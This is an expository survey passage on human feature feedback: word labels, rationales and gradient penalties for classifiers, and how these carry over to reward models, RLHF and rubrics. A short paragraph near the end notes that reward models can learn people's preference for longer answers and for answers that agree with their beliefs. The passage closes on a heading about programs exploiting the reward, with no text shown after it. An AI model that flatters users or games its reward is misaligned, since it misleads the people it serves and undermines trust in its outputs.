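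People's most common error is to label words that are only moderately informative. This usually does little harm if the program doesn't treat every label as strong evidence. People also overlook words such as "ct" and "writes", which are useful because of patterns particular to one collection. Labeled documents can make up for these omissions as long as the program keeps unlabeled words in the vocabulary.

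Repeated confusion between classes is more serious because collecting more answers reinforces the wrong associations. In Poulis and Dasgupta's study, for example, items for sale were repeatedly confused with cars. Asking only whether a word is relevant avoids part of this problem, as the participant without a finance background showed.

The training method has to allow for such errors. Stumpf and colleagues' constraints required the classifier to follow each comment and lowered its accuracy on average. User co-training, locally weighted regression and naive Bayes with imaginary occurrences let other evidence outweigh a person's judgment, and they handled errors better. Only user co-training can be compared directly with the constraints, because Stumpf and colleagues tested both on the same students' comments. Das and colleagues used different data, collected feedback differently and tuned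 each method on 24 additional labeled posts. The tuning let the program give word labels less weight when they were poor, but a new user would not have those posts.

None of these studies tested the effect of context by showing people the same words with and without the surrounding text. Context would clearly help people judge unfamiliar terms such as "ct". It helps people less when they misunderstand the classes, since Poulis and Dasgupta's annotators read whole posts and still picked misleading words.

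## Feature feedback for neural networks and language models

Most of the training methods described so far turn a judgment about "puck" into a larger weight or a higher probability for that word. A neural network has no single number like this to change. It passes its input through several layers, each of which combines the results of the layer before, so the effect of one word depends on the others. For example, "not" can count heavily against a film in "not worth watching" but hardly at all in "whether or not you like westerns".

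Feedback therefore has to act on something other than a weight. It can act on the network's average predictions, an explanation of each prediction, or the training data. Generalized expectation criteria act on average predictions, and they apply to neural networks unchanged because they require only the predictions and their gradients.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

One simple explanation of a prediction is its *input gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) computed input gradients for a network that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. Some words with large gradients made sense, such as "church" for Christianity, but others did not, such as "edu", which pointed to atheism and presumably came from university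 email addresses.

In their method, people can mark a feature as irrelevant in a given example, and training then penalizes large gradients for that feature. It minimizes

− Σ y_nk · log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

The first sum is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second sum, x_nd is the value of feature d in example n, and A_nd is 1 if someone has marked that feature as irrelevant in that example. The third sum penalizes large weights. If nobody marks anything, the second sum is zero and training proceeds as usual.

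For a linear classifier with two classes, the derivative is (1 − 2p) · w_d, where p is the predicted probability of one class and w_d is the word's weight. Suppose an annotator marks "Tuesday" as irrelevant in a hockey post, the word has a weight of 2, and the classifier gives hockey a probability of 0.98. The penalty is then (0.96 × 2)², or about 3.7, before multiplying by λ₁. With a linear classifier, the method mainly shrinks the weights of irrelevant words, whereas rescaling made it easier for relevant words to have large weights. In a neural network the derivative differs from post to post, so a mark on "not" in one review can apply there without applying everywhere the word appears.

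Ross and colleagues chose to penalize irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because they didn't know how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. Even a very useful feature can have a small gradient when the example is far from the boundary between the classes.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits. Each training image had a small gray square in one corner, and the square's shade revealed the digit. In the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6 percent of the training images correctly but only 55 percent of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the same level as a network trained on images without the squares.

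Another test combined measurements of flowers with measurements from breast cancer samples, so that a classifier could use either set. Accuracy was 92 percent with both sets and fell to 81 percent when the test data lacked the flower measurements. After training with the penalty on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

Marks could also reduce the number of labeled examples a network needed. In a set of small colored images, either of two rules gave the correct class, one about the four corners and the other about three pixels in the top row. Marking every pixel except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant forced the network to use the other rule, which was apparently harder to learn, and lowered accuracy when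 there were few examples.

These are best cases, because the researchers planted the decoys and knew exactly where they were. The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. Researchers usually try several values on held-out data, but data from the same source contain the same decoys. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two sums about equal, and report that being off by a factor of ten has little effect.

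If nobody knows which features are misleading, the program can train networks that rely on different features and let an expert pick the one whose features make the most sense. After training one network, it marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains another. On the digits with decoys, the second network already reached normal accuracy.

### Correcting a prediction's explanation

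Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, put explanations into the active learning loop. Their program, CAIPI, changes the training data and so works with any type of classifier. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks an unlabeled example, for instance by uncertainty sampling.
2. It shows the user the example, its predicted class and the words or pixels that most influenced the prediction.
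3. If the class is wrong, the user corrects it. If the class is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the user marks those parts. If both are right, the user does nothing.
4. For every marked part, the program makes one or more *counterexamples*, which are copies of the example with that part changed and the class unchanged.
5. It adds the labeled example and the counterexamples to the training data and retrains.

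The explanations come from LIME, a method that makes many variants of an example by leaving out parts of it, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The model's weights show which parts mattered. Because LIME picks the variants at random, it can give different explanations for the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that came up most often.

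Suppose CAIPI correctly classifies a post as being about atheism, but its explanation highlights "edu". The user marks the word, and the program adds a copy of the post without "edu", still labeled "atheism". This copy, called a counterexample, is the reverse of Zaidan and colleagues' contrast document. It changes bad evidence instead of good, and the answer has to stay the same.

Teso and Kersting repeated the decoy experiment with pictures of clothing. Without corrections, test accuracy was 48 percent. Adding one counterexample per training image raised it to 82 percent, and adding more raised it slightly above the 85 percent achieved by penalizing gradients. Adding five per image makes the training set six times its original size.

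The simulated user in this experiment marked the decoy in each of the tens of thousands of training images. A real person could correct perhaps a few hundred explanations, and would sometimes miss an irrelevant part or mark a relevant one. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, a simulated user corrected explanations one query at a time, and the highlighted words became more relevant than they did without corrections.

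One study tested whether people notice bad explanations. Seventeen students watched a program learn to classify simple images over five rounds, in three sessions where the predictions were identical but the explanations differed. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 believed that the program had learned the correct rule. When the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, 11 believed it, and when they kept highlighting the wrong ones, only 2 did. Bad explanations were easy to spot here because the images had nine pixels and the students knew the rule. Finding a misleading word in a long document is harder, as the mistakes of Poulis and Dasgupta's annotators showed.

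### Marked words and pretrained models

Since about 2018, most text classifiers have started from a *pretrained* language model. BERT, one of the first, learned to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by continuing to train it on labeled examples of their own task. A pretrained model already has information about which words occur in similar contexts. Word labels used to provide some of that information, so they now have less to add.

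*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested rationales with BERT on three tasks that involve judging whether a text supports a statement. In MultiRC the statement is an answer to a question about a short passage, in FEVER it is a claim to check against Wikipedia, and in E-SNLI the text and the statement are each a single short sentence. The standard method uses two copies of BERT. The first learns to select the words that people marked, and the second predicts the answer from only the selected words. The table shows accuracy in percent.

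| Task | BERT without rationales | Standard rationale training | Best variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Standard training with rationales lowered accuracy on two of the tasks. The best variants did better than plain BERT, although the gain on E-SNLI was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues trained 72 variants for each of the first two tasks and 36 for E-SNLI, so choosing the best ones probably raised the scores in the last column somewhat.

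The best variants all tag each word as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unselected words from the second copy of BERT. This helps explain the improvement, because the second copy can still use a word that the first copy wrongly left out. Word-count classifiers had also done better when the program kept unlabeled words in the vocabulary.

Omissions were also the more harmful error in a separate test. BERT's accuracy on MultiRC was 74 percent when it was given only the human rationales and 68 percent when it was given the full text. This advantage disappeared once about 40 percent of the marked words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy much less. The best MultiRC variant therefore weighted errors on marked words five times as heavily as errors on other words.

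Some rationales were not useful. On about a quarter of the MultiRC examples, BERT gave the wrong answer when given only the rationale, and on 27 percent of those it would have been right with the full text. Ignoring such rationales in training did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks. Carton and colleagues suggest that ignoring them left too little training data.

### Gains on new kinds of data

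All these tests used new examples from the same source as the training data. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, also tested classifiers on text from other sources. A classifier for movie reviews can do well by learning which directors usually make good films, but this doesn't help with restaurant reviews. Words that people mark as reasons, such as "horrible" or "amazing", are more likely to mean the same thing in both.

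They fine-tuned BERT and ELECTRA, a later pretrained model, on 1,200 of the movie reviews for which Zaidan and colleagues had collected rationales. One method trains a model to predict both the label and the marked words. The other first learns to extract the marked words and then classifies a review from those words alone. Neither method needs marked words in new reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

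| Model and test data | Labels only | Predicts label and marks | Classifies from extracted words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, movie reviews | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| BERT, Amazon reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 |
| BERT, tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 |
| ELECTRA, movie reviews | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| ELECTRA, Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| ELECTRA, Amazon reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
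| ELECTRA, tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

The pattern is clearest for ELECTRA. Rationales did not change its accuracy on movie reviews but raised it by up to 15.7 points on Yelp reviews. Rationales also improved BERT's accuracy on movie reviews, so the gains were not limited to new kinds of data. On two other datasets of text about films, the changes ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4.

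BERT's score without rationales is surprisingly low. Zaidan and colleagues' linear classifier reached 88.5 percent on the same collection in 2007, though with 1,600 training reviews and a different test set. Katakkar and colleagues cut each review off at 512 word pieces, which may have removed the verdict from many long reviews. Katakkar and colleagues' linear classifier scored even lower than BERT, with 75.2 percent on movie reviews and close to chance on most other sources. Rationales raised its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 55.7 to 74.8 percent, but part of this gain may be due to the low starting accuracy.

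With rationales for only a quarter of the training reviews, the method that predicts both labels and rationales raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp to 84.5 percent. Accuracy was almost exactly the same with rationales for all the reviews.

Rationales did not help on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On one outside test set, ELECTRA's score fell from 86.5 to 81.9. Katakkar and colleagues suggest a reason in the vocabulary. People had marked 80 percent of all the different words in the inference data at least once, compared with 21 percent in the movie reviews. "Amazing" nearly always indicates a good review, but "dog" can help to show that two sentences agree in one example and that they conflict in the next, so marking "dog" in one example is little help with others.

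The evidence on inference is inconsistent, though. In 2021, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used human explanations to guide a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. The model improved on both familiar and new data. Katakkar and colleagues thought the difference in method might explain the conflict but did not test this.

Later work has not found a simple rule either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes the earlier results as heterogeneous and cites another 2025 study in which rationales did not necessarily improve classification on data from a different domain. The large gains on Yelp and Amazon reviews are therefore better read as evidence about rationales for sentiment, where many words have a stable meaning, than about rationales in general.

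### Keyword rules as training labels

A person has to read each document to provide a rationale. *Data programming*, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, again uses general statements about words, but people write them as small programs, or rules. One rule might vote for hockey if a post contains "puck" and otherwise abstain. The system applies all the rules to the unlabeled documents, combines their votes into provisional labels, and trains a neural network on the result. The network can then learn to use words such as "goalie" that no rule mentions. Researchers call this approach *weak supervision* because the labels take little human effort to produce but are often wrong.

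Generalized expectation criteria need someone to state how strongly "puck" indicates hockey. Weak supervision can estimate the accuracy of a rule from how often it agrees with the others. Suppose three rules all vote on the same baseball and hockey posts, each is equally accurate for both classes, and their mistakes are independent. Two rules with accuracies a and b agree on a share s of the posts, where

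2s − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If the first rule agrees with the second on 74 percent of the posts and with the third on 66 percent, and the second and third agree on 62 percent, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first rule, (2a − 1)² is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so its accuracy is 90 percent (assuming it does better than chance). The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the other two, without any labeled posts. The calculation is unreliable if the rules' mistakes are not independent. Rules for "Stanley" and "Cup" nearly always agree, so they would both look very accurate even if they were wrong together.

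Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weaker Than You Think* that researchers had greatly overestimated the benefits of training networks on labels generated by rules. They tested five training methods on eight datasets and found that all five relied on a set of correctly labeled examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without these examples, the trained networks were no better than the rules themselves. Ignoring the rules and fine-tuning a pretrained model on the correctly labeled examples was simpler and usually worked better.

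On most of the classification tasks, this simple approach needed only ten correct labels per class to outperform one of the best weak supervision methods. With fewer than five per class, the rules still did better. Ten per class means 20 reviews for classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, which would take less than four minutes to label at the 10.8 seconds per document that Settles measured with DUALIST. Recognizing names in text needed between 50 and 400 labeled sentences.

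Zhu and colleagues got better results than with rules alone by training a model first on the rules' labels and then on correct ones. But with 50 correct labels per class, this gained less than one percent over using the correct labels alone on six of the eight datasets. The correct labels helped least when more than 70 percent of them agreed with the rules. If a rule labels posts that mention a puck as hockey, a baseball post that mentions one is therefore a more useful example to label than another hockey post that does.

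Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets were too easy. They confirmed the result on the older tasks, where fewer than 200 labels alone matched rules and labels combined in four of six cases. They then used tasks with more classes or more specialized content. It took more than 1,000 labels to do the same when the task was sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types or product reviews into 31.

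The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels is only about 13 per class, close to the ten per class in Zhu and colleagues' result. The comparisons also differ. For that result, Zhu and colleagues used the correct labels only to choose settings for weak supervision, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on the rules and the labels together.

A small advantage can also look large when measured by the number of labels needed to catch up. The table shows percent accuracy on two of Zhang and colleagues' tasks: recognizing relations between chemicals and proteins in research abstracts, and sorting spoken requests to a voice assistant.

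| Task | Correct labels | Labels only | Rules, then labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals and proteins | 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 200 | 58.5 | 68.5 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 401 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 803 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 1,607 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Voice requests | 127 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Voice requests | 508 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
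| Voice requests | 2,033 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

With 200 labels about chemicals and proteins, adding the rules helped about as much as adding another 200 labels. With 803 labels, the rules added only half a point. The benefit of word labels had shrunk in the same way in the studies from 2006 to 2011.

The quality of the rules also mattered. Zhang and colleagues improved the chemistry rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, which raised the share of correct votes from 55 to 63 percent. Training on labels alone then took about 1,600 examples, rather than 800, to catch up in F1.

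Rules still helped most when a class was rare. One task was to find unfair terms in online contracts, where over 90 percent of the sentences belong to a single class. With 200 labels, F1 was 0.35 for labels alone and 0.58 with rules that a law student had written. The paper's text describes the gap as 5 percent, which doesn't match its table. A small random sample is unlikely to include enough examples of a rare class, as with the stories about Hurricane Mitch.

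Rules can also be reused across languages. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese voice requests into English and applied the English rules to them, without writing any new ones. Training on labels alone took more than 1,000 examples in each language to match the results.

However, both papers measure human effort in labels rather than hours. Zhu and colleagues point out that writing rules takes people who know the subject and can program. Zhang and colleagues looked through 250 labeled examples to write the rules for the product reviews, which the label count does not include. If each bank question took as long to label as one of DUALIST's documents, labeling 1,000 would take three hours, but the questions are short, so it would probably take less. It is unknown whether someone could write and test the 209 keyword rules for that task in the same time.

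### When a language model supplies the words

Nearly all of these experiments fine-tuned models of the BERT generation, released between 2018 and 2020. Larger language models can classify a document from a written description of the classes. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which a model given a prompt and four labeled news stories reached 85.9 percent accuracy on a four-topic task. Their weak supervision method reached 84.2 percent with keyword rules and 20 labeled stories.

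Zhu and colleagues also tested how pretraining affects a model's response to bad rules by training three models only on the rules' labels. The models pretrained on one million and ten million words soon reproduced the rules' mistakes. The model pretrained on 100 billion words at first predicted the correct labels better than it predicted the rules' labels, and it copied the mistakes only if training went on too long. More pretraining made a model less dependent on the accuracy of the word rules, but it also left the model less to learn from them.

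A language model can also do the annotator's job. Zhang and colleagues cite several systems from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model writes the labeling rules as program code. According to its paper's title, the 2024 system Alchemist is 500 times cheaper than having a language model label the data. The saving is plausible because the model writes each rule once, and a computer can then apply it to millions of documents at almost no cost. A person can also read a list of keywords and delete the bad ones, which is much harder with a million separate labels.

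Language models should be good at labeling obvious words, such as "puck" for hockey, because these associations are common knowledge. They will probably be worse at the words that human annotators missed. A model given only the class names cannot infer that "bell" indicates stories about the Nobel Prizes in one badly translated news collection, or how an Enron employee decided which messages were personal. It would need documents from the collection or information from someone who knows it. Human word labels will therefore probably remain most useful for conventions specific to a collection and for personal definitions of a class, though none of the experiments above tested this.

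The fairest comparison would give people the same amount of time for each method. Wang and colleagues' 2024 study of YouTube comment filters did this, and written instructions to a language model generally worked better. But its keyword rules did not train a model, so the study does not show how 15 minutes of labeling words would compare with 15 minutes of writing instructions if the same language model learned from both.

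## What carries over to learning rewards from people

A program that drives a car or answers questions has to choose among far more possible actions than a document classifier does, and its developers usually can't write a rule for which ones are good. Many developers therefore train a *reward model*, a function that gives higher scores to behavior people prefer, and then train the program to get high scores. For language models, this procedure is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People mostly give this feedback by picking the better of two results, and their choice, like a label on a document, doesn't include the reason for it.

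### What one comparison reveals

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, like the total of a linear classifier:

R(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … + θ_N f_N(x)

Here f_j(x) is the value of feature j in option x, such as whether an answer cites a source, and θ_j is its weight. The *Bradley–Terry model* converts two rewards into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

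If d_j is the value of feature j in A minus its value in B, then R(A) − R(B) is the sum of θ_j d_j over all features. Learning from comparisons is therefore the same problem as training a two-class logistic regression on labeled documents, with the differences d_j in place of the word counts.

Suppose two answers to a medical question differ in eight yes-or-no features. Answer A has a source, an example, a warning and a list, while answer B has a joke, a compliment, a summary and a table. If a person prefers A, the most one can conclude is that

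θ_source + θ_example + θ_warning + θ_list > θ_joke + θ_compliment + θ_summary + θ_table

This is weak evidence about any single weight. If every weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the person picks at random when the sums are equal, choosing A raises the probability that the source has a positive weight from 50 to only 64 percent. A correct answer to "Other things equal, do you prefer an answer with a source?" raises it to 100 percent but gives no information about the other seven weights. Someone who says that only the source and the warning matter gives more information, because this sets the other six weights to zero.

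People could also state how strongly a feature counts, as they do with generalized expectation (GE) criteria. The following translation is only an illustration, and none of the experiments below trained a model this way. Suppose a person expects an answer with a source to win 90 percent of the time, other things equal. All the other differences are then zero, so

1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) = 0.9, which gives θ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

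An expected win rate of 60 percent would give a weight of 0.4, but only if other things are equal. A reference distribution for "puck", by contrast, covers all posts that contain the word, whatever else they contain. Similarly, a 90 percent win rate across real pairs would constrain only the model's average prediction, and it could be partly due to length if answers with sources also tend to be longer.

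### Matching the features of people's behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from what people do instead of asking them to compare options. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Their model gives a route a probability proportional to e^R, and training changes each weight in proportion to

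average value in the drivers' routes − average value in the model's routes

If the drivers average six miles of interstate per trip and the model's routes average four, the method raises the weight on interstate miles until the averages match. Many probability distributions over routes can match the averages, so the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. The model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 percent for the fastest route.

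GE training and the taxi model both adjust weights until an average matches a target. GE training's targets are people's expectations, while the taxi model's are measurements of how often each feature occurs in people's behavior. The researchers chose those features, and no driver judged any of them. The taxi model therefore has no direct way to use a driver's statement that she avoids hard left turns.

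### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cited Raghavan and colleagues' 2006 work on classifiers and asked a similar question about rewards. Participants watched two simulated drives, picked the one they preferred, and said which of seven features was most responsible for their choice. The features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

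The program treats the answer as noisy evidence about the weights:

P(person names feature j) ∝ e^(β · |θ_j d_j|)

β is higher for people who reliably name the feature with the largest effect. (The paper's main formula takes the absolute value of d_j only, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. A later formula takes it of the whole product.) Suppose that, under one set of weights, speed contributes 1.2 to the difference between two drives, distance to other cars contributes 0.4, and the other features contribute nothing. With β = 2.5, the person would name speed with probability 0.72 and distance with probability 0.10. If she names distance, this set of weights becomes less likely, but the program doesn't rule it out.

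Ten students each answered 20 questions that asked only for comparisons and 20 that also asked about features. The program learned one reward from each set. The students then chose between the drives that the two rewards produced in ten new traffic situations, and 74 percent of the time they preferred the drive from the reward learned with feature questions.

Some of this gain may have come from better comparisons. In a pilot study, people compared drives more reliably when the program also asked about features. Based on the estimated noise levels, if two drives differed in reward by 0.5, people would pick the better one 94 percent of the time with feature questions and 69 percent without. Basu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons were easier because the program had selected drives that differed in only a few features.

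In the main task of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a program had to learn which mushrooms a forager prefers, based on six features such as color and smell. People compared two mushrooms as a whole and feature by feature, and described which features mattered to them. The program assumed that any feature they didn't mention was irrelevant, and created new training pairs by swapping the values of irrelevant features between the two mushrooms while keeping the preference the same. With four irrelevant features, one comparison yields up to 15 extra pairs. Teso and Kersting's counterexamples for classifiers use the same idea.

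In simulations, this combination learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than the other methods, especially when only one feature mattered. A second task represented airline flights with eight features and used descriptions people had written in an earlier study. GPT-4 converted the descriptions into lists of relevant features, and the program again learned faster than it did from comparisons alone.

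Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each of three types of question, and got similar results. However, they gave the participants the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study tested whether people can communicate a preference, not whether they know which features they care about.

### Marking errors in long answers

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark three types of errors in a language model's answers: irrelevant or repetitive passages, unsupported facts and missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each type and added up the weighted scores. For example, the relevance model gives +1 for each part of a sentence that it classifies as free of relevance errors and −1 for each of the others. For comparison,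 the same people ranked pairs of answers by overall quality. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

People then judged the resulting language models' answers to 200 questions. Answers from the model trained on marked errors were more complete on 19.5 percent of the questions and less complete on 9.5 percent. They were better overall on 61 questions (30.5 percent) and worse on 49 (24.5 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

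The reward model for completeness picked the more complete answer in 70.9 percent of pairs, while the one for overall preference predicted people's choices in 57.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent for both. But the two models predict different things, so the gap mainly shows that completeness is easier to predict than overall preference.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea of rationales in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. One of them, Jason Eisner, had worked on the 2007 movie-review experiments. Annotators compared two long answers, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy." This took 455 seconds per pair, 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better answer. The language model that had written the answers then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time.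 The researchers trained the model directly on pairs of consecutive versions, with the newer version preferred, and did not use a separate reward model.

Four people compared the results on new questions. Training on the rewritten passages gave an Elo rating (the scoring system used in chess) of 1634, compared with 1465 for training on ordinary comparisons. This difference corresponds to winning about 73 percent of the time, but it is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test having the model rewrite its answers without human marks, so the marks may account for only part of the gain.

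### Reasons that rule out a coincidence

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stated reason can keep a reward model from learning the wrong feature. In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the training data. A reward model can fit every comparison using color alone and then fail when the larger cube is blue.

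In their method, a network represents each recorded movement as a vector φ, and a language model represents the reason, "the cube is larger", as a vector ψ. The program splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

If ψ points along the first axis, for example, the vector (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4). Each part contributes separately to the reward. Training requires the reason part to explain the preference and penalizes any difference between the two movements' remaining parts. The table shows the percentage of new pairs in which the reward model scored the correct movement higher.

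| Training | Colors as in training | Colors swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons, one task | 98.0 | 54.0 |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 95.3 | 60.0 |
| With reasons, adapted from Peng and colleagues | 94.0 | 62.0 |
| With reasons, Hwang and colleagues | 99.3 | 82.0 |

Accuracy with swapped colors was still 78.3 percent when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. Training on four tasks gave less consistent results. For pulling the larger cube, the method adapted from Peng and colleagues was more accurate, at 91.3 percent compared with 86.0 percent. A program generated all the reasons, so they were always correct, unlike real people's reasons.

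### Lists of criteria

Developers of language models increasingly use *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good response to a particular request. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes rewards based on rubrics as a new paradigm, but the formula is a familiar one. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, another language model acts as a judge and sets s_k to 1 if the response meets criterion k and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

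R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

If citing a source has a weight of 3 and warning about side effects has a weight of 2, a response that cites a source but doesn't warn about side effects scores 3/5, or 0.6. This score is a linear reward over named features, with the weights stated in advance instead of learned from comparisons.

Criteria written by people have been much better than those written by language models. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that the model DeepSeek-v3.2 judged only 38.8 percent of pairs correctly without a rubric, which is below chance, presumably because the benchmark overrepresents pairs in which the worse response looks better. With its own rubrics, the model judged 57.8 percent correctly. Human rubrics added about another 26 points, and this further gain was similar for all the judge models. On another benchmark, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from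 57.0 to 50.6 percent when it used its own rubrics.

The advantage of human-written rubrics may not last. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 82.8 percent on RubricBench with criteria chosen to tell good responses from bad ones, compared with 83.1 percent for human rubrics. According to the paper, models normally write criteria that describe a good response, but these may not distinguish it from a slightly worse one. Das and colleagues similarly found that a close relation to a topic did little to make a word informative.

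### Which findings from text classification hold

Word labels helped most when there were few labeled documents, and Peng and colleagues' feature judgments helped most when there were few comparisons. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, 277 training pairs from the rewriting steps gave a rating of 1620, and using all 1,303 added only 14 points. In Hwang and colleagues' colored-cube tasks, however, the benefit of giving reasons kept growing. When they increased the comparisons per task from 1,000 to 2,000, accuracy with reasons rose from 82.0 to 91.3 percent, while the other methods improved only slightly. More comparisons can't separate size from color if the larger cube is red in every one of them, whereas more labeled posts can correct a coincidence about "Tuesday".

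Counting questions instead of time can still make feature feedback look too good. Basu and colleagues gave both methods 20 questions, but each feature question required two answers. In the mushroom study, comparing every feature took significantly longer than comparing whole mushrooms. The group that also described the important features did not take significantly longer, which is odd because each question required more from them. With 12 people per group, differences between participants could explain this.

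In studies that timed annotators on long answers, feature feedback added little or no time, because comparing two long answers is already slow. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators could have made about 109 ordinary comparisons in the time they needed for 100 marked pairs. Nine more comparisons would hardly make up for a difference of 169 rating points.

Letting users skip unclear feature questions helped in Basu and colleagues' simulations, at least for the one reward function they reported. After 40 questions, the program assigned the true weights a probability of 0.016 when users could skip and 0.012 when they had to answer. But when the program also tried to predict skips while choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect that their rule for choosing questions worked badly with these predictions.

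The learner also has to interpret skipped features correctly. Peng and colleagues' program treats every feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant, so if someone forgot to mention smell, the program would learn that smell doesn't matter. Raghavan and colleagues' rescaling was safer in this respect because it left unmarked words at their normal counts.

The results also mostly support treating judgments as evidence that other data can outweigh. When simulated users named the wrong feature more often than Basu and colleagues' program expected, the learned reward got worse, but it was still at least about as good as one learned from comparisons alone. However, these mistakes were random, and repeatedly confusing the same features could do more harm.

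Hwang and colleagues compared the strict version shown in the table with a more lenient one. The strict version penalizes any difference unrelated to the reason, while the lenient version only encourages the reason to account for more of the preference than everything else does. With one reason for all comparisons, the strict version was better, at 82.0 percent compared with 63.3. In another test, where the reasons varied and the misleading feature was the background color, the lenient version was better on both tasks, at 79.3 and 90.0 percent compared with 71.3 and 76.0. The second test is probably more realistic, because people usually have more than one reason for their preferences.

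These experiments provide little evidence on whether people endorse too many features, as they did when the features were words. Basu and colleagues allowed only one answer, and Peng and colleagues told participants what to value. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators highlighted an average of 79 words per passage and ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each, although the instructions asked them to help another reader check the point quickly. They seem to have marked too much, but there was no reference to compare their highlights with, and they hardly ever agreed on the exact passages.

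People can also favor a feature without naming it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which people tended to prefer longer answers and answers that agreed with their beliefs. A reward model can learn both tendencies from ordinary comparisons.

### Features without names

In text classification, the vocabulary provides a complete list of words to ask about, but no such list exists for the features of good behavior. A participant in the driving study who cared about smooth braking could not say so, because it was not one of the seven features. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, color or bounciness.

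People who give reasons in ordinary language aren't limited to a fixed list of features, but the model still has to recognize the property they describe. For example, explaining that an answer is condescending helps only if the model's internal representation distinguishes condescending answers from others.

Another approach is to let a program find the features and name them afterward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a weight on each of many internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is named by looking at texts that activate it. One feature, labeled "Guidance and support", responds to a friendly "Take care!" and also to advice on writing stories. This label is less clear than a word like "puck", so someone who endorsed the feature might not know what they were rewarding.

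### When a program exploits the reward

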